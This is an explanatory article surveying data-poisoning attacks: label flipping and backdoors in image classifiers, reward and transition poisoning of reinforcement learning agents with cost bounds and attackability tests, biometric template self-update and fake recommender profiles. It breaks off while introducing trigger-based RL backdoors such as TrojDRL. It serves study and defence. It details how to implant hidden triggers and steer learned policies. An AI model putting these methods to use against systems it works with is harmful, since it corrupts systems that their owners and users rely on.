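# Poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning, biometric systems and recommender systems

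## What is data poisoning, and how do agents, biometric systems and recommenders learn?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through the data or feedback it learns from. An attacker adds to or alters this data or feedback, the owner trains the system on it without noticing, and the trained system makes errors that suit the attacker. The training method can work exactly as designed and still produce a corrupted system.

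Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures of computer worms. In 2008 another group put long runs of words from legitimate mail into training emails marked as spam, and the spam filter began to block legitimate mail. Research on recommender systems has its own, slightly older tradition. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, trace simple attacks with invented ratings to work from 2004. Terms varied between research communities, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* partly to give them a common vocabulary.

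### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Poisoning attacks happen while a system is learning, and evasion attacks happen afterwards. In evasion, the attacker leaves the finished system alone and changes an input to it, for example by altering a stop sign slightly so that a car's vision software reads it as a speed limit sign. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the effect of evasion disappears as soon as the attacker stops, whereas poisoning changes what the system has learned. Shutting the attacker out after training therefore does not repair a poisoned system.

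Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters. Model poisoning matters most in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server.

An availability attack, in NIST's terminology, does general damage that makes the system too unreliable to use. A targeted attack aims to cause a chosen wrong outcome on one or a few chosen inputs while leaving everything else unchanged. A backdoor is a behaviour that the attacker plants during training and that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger, such as a pattern in an image, a physical object or a sound. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later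 inputs, because someone has to present the trigger to the finished system.

Papers differ in how they classify backdoor attacks. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks separately, while *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts backdoors among the targeted attacks. The distinction matters in practice because the attacker chooses the targets of a targeted attack in advance, whereas a backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger.

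Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but researchers use them to test how a system would perform in the worst case.

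### The baseline: a classifier with mislabelled images

Suppose a company wants software that tells stop signs from speed limit signs. It collects 1,000 labelled photographs of each from outside contributors and trains a neural network f with adjustable parameters θ. Training searches for the parameters that minimise the average error over all N = 2,000 examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures how far the network's answer is from the label. The formula compares the answer with the label, not with the sign that was actually in front of the camera, so training adjusts the parameters to fit a false label in the same way as a correct one.

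A malicious contributor who supplied 400 of the stop sign photographs could label them all "speed limit", an attack called label flipping. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data the attacker controls, would be 20 percent. Vassilev and colleagues describe label flipping as a simple black-box strategy that may need a large share of the data to do general damage. It is also fairly easy to notice, because accuracy drops when the company tests the network on trusted photographs.

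To plant a backdoor, the contributor would put the same small mark on perhaps 20 of the stop sign photographs and relabel only those as "speed limit". Only the mark distinguishes them from the correctly labelled stop signs, so the network can reduce its error by associating the mark with "speed limit". If it does, it still classifies stop signs without the mark correctly. The company's test photographs do not contain the mark, so the accuracy figure looks normal. BadNets, the first backdoor attack of this kind, dates from 2017.

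If the company labels the photographs itself, the contributor controls the images but not the labels. Attacks under this restriction are called "clean-label" attacks. They are more realistic in many settings but typically need more poisoned samples.

*SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in image data, sets out assumptions about the attacker and defender that are common in this literature. The attacker can change some images and, where necessary, their labels, but cannot control the model or the training procedure. The defender controls the training and sees all the data, but does not know whether any of it is poisoned, at what rate, or with which trigger.

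More ambitious attackers calculate their poison. They look for the malicious data D_M that best serves their goal, given that the owner will train on the clean data D and D_M together:

choose D_M to maximise A(θ\*), where θ\* = the parameters that minimise L on D and D_M combined

A stands for the attacker's goal, such as a high error rate or one particular wrong answer. This is called a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. Solving it takes a lot of computation, since every change to D_M alters the model the owner would train. Attackers without access to the real system can run the calculation on a substitute model and hope that the result also works on the real system.

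Vassilev and colleagues state that data poisoning applies to every form of machine learning. The bilevel problem has the same structure in each system, but the training data D can consist of rewards, face images or film ratings instead of labelled photographs, and who can write to D also varies.

### Reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a method for problems in which one decision affects the next. An agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. This move is called a transition and may involve chance. P(s, a, s′) denotes the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The agent receives no labels showing the correct action, so it has to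 learn from the rewards which actions lead to good results, sometimes many steps later.

What the agent tries to maximise is usually the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it needs 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Discounting can also be read as assuming that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds.

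Many learning methods store a Q-value for each pair of state and action. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines Q(s, a) as the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For example, a warehouse robot at a junction can go left, which earns 1 point at once and ends the task, or right, which earns nothing at first and 2 points one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the Q-value of going left is 1 and that of going right is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot should go right. With γ = 0.4, going right is worth only 0.8, so it should go left.

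The robot does not know these values at the start. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it corrects its estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α scales the correction, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. Because the observed reward r enters the formula directly, a false reward distorts the estimate for the action just taken. Each estimate also depends on the estimates for the next state, so the error can spread to the estimates for earlier decisions.

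An agent that trains online learns while it acts, and its choices determine which data it sees. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed record of past states, actions and rewards. Some other agent or controller collected that record, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, and the agent acts in the real environment only after it has learned its policy. During training, it therefore cannot test an action and discover that a recorded reward was wrong. Some papers on poisoning use "offline" for a simpler case, in which the agent receives a complete description of the rewards and transitions and computes the best policy from it.

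Theoretical work often assumes a "no-regret" learner. Regret is the reward that the agent has missed, compared with an agent that followed the best policy from the first step. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study tasks without an end point, where the average reward per step replaces the discounted sum, and write the regret after T steps as

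Regret(T) = ρ\* · T − (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1})

where ρ\* is the average reward of the best policy. A no-regret learner still makes mistakes, but its expected regret grows more slowly than T. If it grows like the square root of T, for example, the agent has lost about 100 points after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and about 1,000 points after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. The assumption is convenient for an attacker, who can rely on it without knowing the agent's algorithm. It is a promise about the rewards that reach the agent, and it says nothing about whether those rewards are genuine.

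In a closed simulator, usually only the people who run the training can change the rewards and transitions. An offline agent depends on whoever collected or stored its records. Agents that learn from the public are more exposed. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues note that recommendation systems and virtual assistants draw rewards from user feedback, which a malicious seller can supply through fake purchases or reviews. Outsiders can also affect transitions. For example, in a system that manages a company's stock, the next state depends on market supply and demand.

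### Biometric systems

A biometric system recognises people by a physical or behavioural trait such as a face, a fingerprint or a voice. Learning happens in two places. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes the usual sequence for face recognition. During development, engineers train a neural network on a large set of labelled faces. The network learns to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that embeddings of the same person are close together and those of different people are far apart.

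The owner of a new phone was almost certainly not in that collection, and does not need to be. At enrolment the phone takes one or more pictures of the owner, computes their embeddings and stores the result as the owner's template. When someone later looks at the camera, the phone computes a new embedding x and compares it with the template t. It accepts the person if the distance is small enough:

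accept if d(x, t) ≤ τ

The number τ is the matching threshold. Open-set recognition compares embeddings to recognize people who were not in the network's training data. It makes biometric systems practical because nobody has to retrain the network for each new user.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false accept rate is the share of attempts by other people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of attempts by the rightful user that it wrongly refuses. If 1,000 strangers try a phone and it opens for 2 of them, the false accept rate is 0.2 percent. If it refuses its owner in 30 of 1,000 attempts, the false reject rate is 3 percent. A stricter threshold lowers the false accept rate and raises the false reject rate. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.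 The rates also matter to an attacker, because a phone that starts to refuse its owner arouses suspicion, and the owner may enrol again.

Unlocking a phone is an example of verification, in which the system compares one person with one template and accepts or rejects the match. In identification, the system searches a whole database to find out who a person is, as the police might do with a photograph of a suspect. Identification is harder because it requires more comparisons. With a false accept rate of 0.1 percent per comparison and 1,000 people in the database, a stranger would match at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, if the comparisons were independent. Operators of large databases therefore need a much stricter threshold than phone makers do.

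An attacker can try to poison either the network or the template, which require different kinds of access. The network's developers and anyone whose pictures they collect can influence its training data, but not once the network is on the phone. The template belongs to a single user, who supplies its data at enrolment. Lovisotto and colleagues observe that commercial devices protect the stored file so well that an attacker cannot edit it directly. However, many systems automatically add accepted samples to the template to keep up with ageing and other changes. Through this process, called template self-update, anyone the sensor accepts can alter the template.

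### Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which films, products or articles a person will like. Its basic material is the user-item matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The cells hold ratings, or simpler traces such as clicks and purchases, and on a real platform nearly all of them are empty. A very small matrix of ratings from 1 to 5 could look like this:

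| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Ana has not seen film D. Her other ratings resemble Ben's, and Ben liked it, so the system predicts that she will like it too. This method, called collaborative filtering, uses other users' rows to fill the gaps in one user's row, and it needs no information about the films themselves. Strangers' ratings can therefore change what Ana sees. If many new rows matched Ana's ratings for films A to C and gave film D the lowest rating, her predicted rating for D would fall.

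Matrix factorisation is a common way to do this at scale. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list entry by entry and adding up the products reproduces the known ratings. The same calculation then fills in the empty cells. The lists are embeddings, much like those of a face recognition network, and training adjusts all of them together.

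Users rarely see the predicted ratings. They see a top-N list, which contains the N items with the highest predictions (many papers write K for N). An attack that promotes an item succeeds when the item enters these lists, and the usual measure of that is the hit ratio. Wang and colleagues define it as

HitRatio@K = (1 / (|U| · |T|)) Σ |T ∩ R_u|

where U is the set of users, T the set of items the attacker wants to promote, R_u the list of K items that user u receives, and the sum runs over all users. If a platform has 1,000 users and a single promoted film turns up in 30 of their top-10 lists, the hit ratio at 10 is 3 percent. In ordinary evaluations of recommenders the same name usually refers to how often the list contains an item that the user really went on to choose, so a high value there is good news.

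Some studies instead report the prediction shift, which is the average change in the promoted items' predicted ratings. The two measures can give different results. A film whose predicted rating rises from 2.1 to 3.4 shows a large shift, but it still won't appear in a user's top ten if the tenth-best film has a predicted rating of 4.5.

A recommender is usually the easiest of the three systems for outsiders to add training data to. Every account holder adds to the matrix with each rating or click, and an attacker can add false preferences through fake profiles, which are accounts created only for that purpose. Sellers also supply the pictures and descriptions of their products, which many newer recommenders use as training data alongside the matrix.

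## How can altered rewards teach an agent the attacker's policy, and when does this fail?

In reward poisoning, an attacker chooses a target policy and alters an agent's rewards until that policy appears to earn more than any other. The agent then learns the target policy by the same process that would otherwise have taught it the best one. The attack needs no trigger, unlike a backdoor, so the agent follows the target policy all the time.

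Large changes to the rewards take effort and attract attention, so most papers look for the smallest change that works. They write the attack as an optimisation problem:

choose r′ to minimise ‖r′ − r‖, such that Q′(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q′(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a ≠ π†(s)

Here r stands for the true rewards, r′ for the false ones and π† for the target policy. Q′ contains the Q-values an agent would learn from the false rewards. The double bars denote the size of the change in rewards, for example the sum of all changes or the largest single one. The positive margin ε makes the target action's Q-value strictly higher than that of any other action in every state.

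### Poisoning a fixed dataset

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem for agents that learn offline. The learner estimates the environment from its records by averaging the rewards for each state-action pair and counting how often each transition occurred. It then computes the best policy for the estimated environment. The attacker sees all the records before training, knows how the learner makes its estimates, and can rewrite the rewards but not the states or actions.

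With a finite number of states and actions, this is a convex problem, which means that standard software can find the cheapest attack. A solution always exists. For any table of Q-values, the attacker can work backwards to rewards that produce it:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected highest Q-value in the next state)

An attacker who can change rewards without limit can teach the agent any policy, however bad. The attacker chooses a table of Q-values in which the target action has the highest value in every state, then computes the rewards that produce those values. With γ = 0.9, for instance, a reward of 0.1 for every target action and −0.9 for every other action gives Q-values of 1 and 0.

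How much the attacker must change the rewards depends on how bad the target policy looked before the attack. Ma and colleagues proved lower and upper bounds on the size of this change. Both are proportional to the sum of the margin and the largest lead that any other action has over the target action in the clean data. An attacker can estimate this lead before solving for the altered rewards.

In the smallest experiment, an agent in one of two states can stay or move to the other. Staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0, so with γ = 0.9 the Q-values are 10 for staying and 9 for moving. The attacker wants the agent to move at every step, with the Q-value for moving higher by a margin of at least 1. The smallest change to the rewards that achieves this swaps them in all four records, which also swaps the Q-values.

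Changing rewards does not always change the policy. Engineers sometimes speed up training with reward shaping, which alters the rewards but preserves the best policy. When Ma and colleagues applied reward shaping to the same four records, every reward fell by 1. Each reward changed by as much as in the attack, but the agent still learned to stay.

Some of the larger attacks needed only tiny changes to the rewards. In one test, a simulated vehicle's controller learned from 400 recorded steps of random driving. The clean controller steered the vehicle to the point (0, 0), and the poisoned one steered it close to (0, 1). The square root of the summed squares was 0.73 for the reward changes, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. This controller can learn only linear rules, so the attacker had to choose a target policy that some reward function could have produced.

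These attackers know a great deal about their victim. *COPA* (2022), a paper on certifying policies learned offline, calls it an open problem to poison an offline dataset without tailoring the attack to the learning algorithm.

### Changing the transitions

An attacker may find it easier to change what happens after an action than to change the action's reward. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues studied both kinds of attack on agents that maximise their average reward per step. They proved that the attacker only needs to compare the target policy with the policies that differ from it in a single state. In a task with 100 states and two actions, that means 100 comparisons instead of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1.

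Their reward attack always has a solution, as does that of Ma and colleagues, but their attack on transitions does not always have one. For example, if every state and action gives the same reward, all policies have the same average reward, and changing the transitions cannot favour one of them. When the transition attack is possible, the attacker can make each unwanted action more likely to lead to the state with the lowest expected future reward. In a test with four states, the reward attack succeeded at every margin from 0 to 1, while the transition attack became impossible above 0.85.

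### Why the cost can grow more slowly than training time

An attacker who rewrites a dataset has to make each change only once, but during online training the attacker has to intervene every time the agent receives a false reward. This favours a different attack.

Suppose action a gives a reward of 1.0, action b gives 0.4, and the attacker wants the agent to choose b. The attacker could lower a's reward by 0.35 and raise b's by 0.35, so that b gives 0.75 and a gives 0.65. In a dataset, splitting the change between the two actions keeps the largest single change small. In online training, however, the attacker has to alter the reward by 0.35 at every step, even when the agent already chooses b, which adds up to a total change of 3,500 over 10,000 steps.

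The attacker can alter the rewards much less by leaving b alone and lowering a's reward by 0.7, to 0.3, only when the agent chooses a. If the agent chooses a in 100 of 10,000 steps, the changes total 100 × 0.7 = 70. The agent loses far more, collecting 4,060 points of true reward instead of the 10,000 it could have earned from a.

A good learner keeps the attacker's cost low. Under the false rewards, the reward for a is 0.1 lower than for b, so each try of a adds 0.1 to the agent's regret. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the number of tries and the attacker's cost must too. If the tries grow like the square root of training time, from 100 in 10,000 steps to 1,000 in a million, the attacker's total cost rises from 70 to 700, but the cost per step falls from 0.007 to 0.0007.

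Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. They gave an upper bound on the expected number of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy. The bound is proportional to the agent's regret plus a constant, and inversely proportional to the margin. A larger margin makes the agent settle on the target policy sooner but requires larger changes to the rewards. They also simulated attacks on an agent that used UCRL, a well-known no-regret algorithm. When the attack left the rewards of target actions unchanged, the average change to the rewards fell over time. When it altered those rewards too, the total change grew in proportion to time.

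### How much the attacker needs to know

The attacker in that work knows the environment's true rewards and transitions. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues designed an attack called U2 for an attacker who knows neither these nor the victims' learning algorithms. U2 targets a series of learners that take turns in the same environment, such as virtual assistants that each adapt to their own user.

U2 begins by making the first learners explore. The attacker replaces each of their rewards with 0 or 1, chosen at random with equal probability. Every action is then equally good on average, so a competent learner cannot rule out any of them without trying it many times. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions. Once these records have narrowed down the possible environments, the attacker computes penalties that would work in all that remain. The attacker then applies these penalties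 to all later learners and leaves the rewards for the target actions unchanged.

The cost per step in this second phase exceeds that of the best attack with full knowledge by at most a margin the attacker sets in advance. A smaller margin requires more exploration. Exploration's share of the average cost shrinks as the number of learners grows, so the attack suits long series of learners.

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents a less demanding method that works on a single learner. The attacker estimates the rewards but not the transitions, and compensates by setting larger penalties for unwanted actions.

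*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who knows the environment and can also read a Q-learning agent's current Q-values. A non-adaptive attack gives the same false reward whenever the agent takes a certain action in a certain state, while an adaptive attack also takes into account what the agent has learned so far.

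Adaptivity helps because an agent may rarely visit the states the attacker wants to target. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait until the agent reaches them by chance, and in the worst case the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker can use rewards to lure the agent there. The attack by Zhang and colleagues first teaches the desired action in the target state farthest from the agent's starting point, then works through the nearer ones without undoing the earlier lessons. If there are only a few target states, the time needed in grid worlds grows polynomially with the size of the environment.

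Zhang and colleagues tested this on a chain of five states in which the attacker wants the agent to run into a wall at one end. Their hand-designed non-adaptive attack, which could change each reward by up to 0.2, took about 9,430 of 100,000 steps to make the agent's Q-values match the target policy. The adaptive attack took about 30, but it could change rewards by up to 1, which explains part of the difference. When the limit was 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones.

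### Attacks on deep reinforcement learning

Most of these methods treat each state-action pair separately. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this does not carry over to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy or the Q-values. A robot with continuous joint positions, for example, has infinitely many states. Some of the earlier attacks also require at least as much computation as training the agent. Xu and colleagues instead use simple attacks that falsify the reward on a small fraction of the steps, but these only make the agent perform badly and do not teach it a chosen policy.

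Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present an attack that does. An earlier version, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes the method in detail. At each step, the attacker compares the agent's action with the target action and subtracts a penalty:

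false reward = true reward − Δ × d(action, target action)

The distance d runs from 0 to 1. With discrete actions such as "left" and "right", it is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. With continuous actions such as motor forces, it grows in proportion to the difference between the agent's action and the target action. The attacker needs to know the target policy and see the agent's states and actions, but does not need to know the algorithm, the transitions or the reward function. Xu and Singh call this attack the "adaptive target attack", but by Zhang and colleagues' definition it would be non-adaptive, because the penalty does not depend on what the agent has learned.

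The analysis assumes that, with probability at least 1 − p, the agent learns well enough to keep its actions within an average distance δ of the best ones during training. The expected total penalty over T steps is then at most (δ + p) × T × Δ, where Δ is the maximum penalty per step. If δ and p add up to 0.05 and Δ is 3, the bound for 240,000 steps is 36,000, or 0.15 per step. For fixed δ and p, the bound grows in proportion to training time, so it shows that the average penalty per step stays low but not that it shrinks.

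Xu and Singh tested the attack on two standard simulations. In MountainCar, a car has to climb out of a valley, and in HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional legged robot learns to run. The target policies ranged from random to expert. With a large enough penalty, the agents' actions came close to the target actions in both tasks. With a very small penalty, the attack had hardly any effect, presumably because the target policy was no longer the best under the false rewards.

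In another test, the attacker had a fixed budget and had to stop when it ran out. The agents mostly kept choosing target actions afterwards, because they rarely tried the alternatives and were slow to discover that the penalties had gone. A rival attack that rewarded target actions as well as penalising the others did worse. It used some of its budget at every step and ran out early, after which the agent learned from the true rewards to correct its policy.

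### When the attacker cannot change rewards by enough

Real systems often limit what a reward can be. A rating might run from 1 to 5, for example, or the software might discard implausible values. For Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues calculated how large a change the attacker needs. If no reward changes by more than Δ, no Q-value can shift by more than Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run. The best action can lose at most that much and another action can gain at most that much, so the agent still ends up with the right policy if

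Δ < (1 − γ) × (smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state) / 2

They also found an upper threshold above which an attack is sure to be possible:

Δ > (1 + γ) × (largest lead of another action over the target action) / 2

The warehouse robot had Q-values of 1 for going left and 1.8 for going right, a gap of 0.8, with γ = 0.9. Reward changes below 0.04 cannot mislead the robot, and changes above 0.76 are enough to make it go left. The formulas don't determine whether an attack can succeed between these values, but in this simple case a direct calculation shows that it becomes possible at about 0.28. On the five-state chain, the two thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132, and the attacks succeeded at 0.1, below the upper threshold.

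Zhang and colleagues derive a defence from this result, in which designers choose rewards that leave a wide gap between the best action and the rest. The defence works only if there is a limit on how much the attacker can change each reward, since an attacker with no limit can overcome any gap.

Rangi and colleagues studied attackers who must keep every reward between 0 and 1 and leave the rewards of target actions unchanged. Without the second constraint, the total tampering would grow in proportion to training time. They constructed a case in which no such attack can succeed. An agent in one of two rooms decides twice whether to stay or switch rooms. The reward for staying is 0.25 in room 1 and 0.6 in room 2, and the reward for switching is 1 in either room. The attacker wants the agent always to stay.

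From room 1, staying twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Under the true rewards, switching first and then staying earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The attacker can cut the reward for switching only to 0, and cannot change the 0.6 because staying is a target action. Switching first still earns at least 0.6, so the agent has no reason to stay in room 1. Without the lower limit, the attacker could succeed by setting the reward for switching to −0.2.

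An attacker who can also override the agent's actions can instead make the agent stay whenever it tries to switch, and report a reward of 0. The agent never reaches the better room, so it appears to earn only 0.25 by switching first. Rangi and colleagues proved that this combined attack works in every environment of the type they studied.

Rangi and colleagues also compared the total cost of attacks in different settings, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. In the comparison, T is the length of training and L is the number of learners. They derived the figures for the earlier papers themselves, for learners whose regret grows roughly like √T.

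| Source of the attack | What the attacker knows about the environment | Limits on rewards | What the attacker changes | Growth of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues | Everything | None | Rewards | √T |
| Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues | Everything | None | Transitions | √T, under certain conditions |
| Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues | Nothing at first | None | Rewards | T log L + L√T |
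| Rangi and colleagues | Nothing at first | None | Rewards | √T |
| Rangi and colleagues | Everything or nothing | 0 to 1 | Rewards only, or actions only | No guarantee of success |
| Rangi and colleagues | Everything or nothing | 0 to 1 | Rewards and actions | √T |

### A test for whether an attack can work

The counterexample shows that some environments resist attacks that change the rewards little in total, but not how to recognise those environments. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for linear Markov decision processes, or linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, d numbers φ(s, a), called features, describe each pair of state s and action a. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a) · θ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and each step h has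 its own weights θ_h.

The test looks for false weights θ† that give the target policy the largest possible margin:

maximise ε, subject to

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h
3. ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

The first constraint requires the target action's Q-value under the false weights, Q†, to exceed that of every other action by at least ε, at each step and in each state that the target policy can reach. The second requires the false weights to give the target actions their true rewards, so the attacker changes no rewards when the agent takes those actions. The third limits the size of the false weights to what this class of environments allows. The problem is convex, and standard software can solve it when there are finitely many states and actions.

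Under the theorem, an environment is attackable for a given target policy if and only if the largest possible ε is above zero. "Attackable" means that the attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with a total attack cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the largest ε is zero or negative, the environment is "intrinsically robust", and the attack cost must grow in proportion to training time even against an ordinary algorithm with no special defence.

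A small example with one decision and one feature shows how this robustness arises. The feature is 1 for action a and 0.5 for action b, and the true weight is 0.8, so the reward is 0.8 for a and 0.4 for b. The attacker wants the agent to choose b but must leave b's reward at 0.4. Since 0.5 × θ† must equal 0.4, the false weight θ† has to be 0.8, the same as the true one. The reward for a therefore stays 0.4 higher than the reward for b, the largest possible ε is −0.4, and the attack fails.

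The attacker could still report a false reward of 0.3 whenever the agent tries a. Suppose the agent has tried a 100 times and b 9,900 times, and fits its weight by least squares. The estimate is about 0.78, because the many true rewards for b outweigh the false ones for a. The agent then predicts 0.78 for a and 0.39 for b, so it goes back to a and the attacker has to falsify the reward again. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, the agent learned about each action separately. In this framework, that means giving each action its own feature, which lets the attacker lower the agent's estimate for a without affecting its estimate for b.

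The theorem covers some of the earlier results as special cases. If every state-action pair has its own feature and a limit on each reward change replaces the third constraint, the theorem gives the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues. For the two-room example of Rangi and colleagues, it gives ε = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe an attack that doesn't require knowing the environment's parameters. Under several further assumptions, its cost grows roughly like T^(3/4), faster than √T but slower than training time. If this attack finds no solution, a different attack might still work.

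### Tests on deep reinforcement learning environments

Few realistic environments are linear in any obvious set of features, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the theory with CTRL, a neural network method for learning features that make an environment approximately linear. They applied it to HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. The target policies made the robot run backwards, the car climb the wrong hill and the pendulum stay at a right angle instead of balancing upright.

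For each task, they collected 100 learned representations that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. They measured whether the attacker's total changes to the rewards levelled off and whether the agent learned the target behaviour.

| Task | Vulnerable: spending levelled off | Vulnerable: agent learned target behaviour | Robust: spending did not level off | Robust: agent did not learn target behaviour |
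|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test predicted the outcome well, but it was wrong more often when it classed a case as robust, which is the error that matters most to a defender. In 7 to 12 percent of those cases, the agent learned the attacker's behaviour.

The results apply to the learned representations, not necessarily to the underlying tasks. CTRL is random, so it produced both vulnerable and robust representations of the same task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold in the original environment, which is often non-linear. The results therefore do not establish whether HalfCheetah itself is robust or vulnerable. A developer could use the test to check one agent's features against one target policy, but another agent with different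 features could still be vulnerable.

This also helps explain how some environments can be robust despite the "universal" attack of Xu and Singh. Their analysis assumes that the agent can learn the best policy under the false rewards. An agent with only one feature, as in the example above, cannot, because no single weight fits both the honest and the false rewards. A large neural network can fit many more reward patterns, which probably gives the attacker more options.

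### Learners that tolerate corrupted rewards

Intrinsic robustness comes from the environment and its features. Researchers have also designed algorithms that limit the damage from corrupted data in any environment of a certain type. Rangi and colleagues cite BARBAR-RL, an algorithm by Chen, Du and Jamieson from 2021. Its regret, measured in true rewards, grows at most like

√T + C²

where C is the total corruption and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The learner does not need to identify the false rewards for this guarantee to hold.

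The guarantee is useful only while the total corruption C stays well below √T. After a million episodes, √T is 1,000. If C is 100, the formula gives 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000, or 0.011 per episode. If C is 1,000, the second term alone reaches a million, or 1 per episode, and the guarantee no longer rules out that the agent follows the attacker's policy most of the time. Many of the attacks above use total corruption that grows like √T, which is where the guarantee stops being useful. Rangi and colleagues use the same fact to show that no attack can force its target policy on every efficient learner with total corruption that grows more slowly than √T.

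Such guarantees mostly cover small environments with a finite number of states and actions. Xu, Zeng and Singh note that they do not apply to deep reinforcement learning in general. They discuss one robust algorithm for a simplified deep setting, but its proof requires strong assumptions such as linear Q-values and a finite set of actions. Its designers also tested it against a reward-flipping attack, which Xu and colleagues found to be weak. They warn that tests against weak attacks can create a false sense of security.

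## How is a hidden trigger planted in a reinforcement learning agent?

If an agent always follows the attacker's policy, its owner may notice the bad behaviour in an ordinary test. To plant a backdoor instead, an attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the states in the training data and, in most attacks, falsifies the rewards that go with them.

The attacker has two aims. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the target action, π⁺ the backdoored agent's policy and π a clean agent's policy. V_π(s) is the return that policy π can expect from state s in the clean environment. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, in *SleeperNets*, a paper from 2024, write the aims as two optimisation problems:

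1. Attack success: maximise the average over all states of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), the probability that the agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger.
2. Stealth: minimise the average over all states of |V_π⁺(s) − V_π(s)|, the difference in return between the backdoored and the clean agent.

The stealth condition only requires a backdoored agent to earn about as much return as a clean agent when the trigger is absent, so the two may still act differently.

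### Fixed rewards and two ways they fail

Kiourti and colleagues introduced TrojDRL, one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning, in 2019. Their victims were agents that played Atari video games. At a small share of the training steps, the attacker adds the trigger to what the agent sees and replaces the reward:

false reward = +c if the agent takes a⁺, and −c otherwise

TrojDRL sets c to 1, and in the stronger of its two versions, the attacker also overrides some of the agent's actions. This way of setting the reward is called static reward poisoning, because the false reward does not depend on the state or on what happens next. Rathbun and colleagues constructed two small environments in which static reward poisoning fails.

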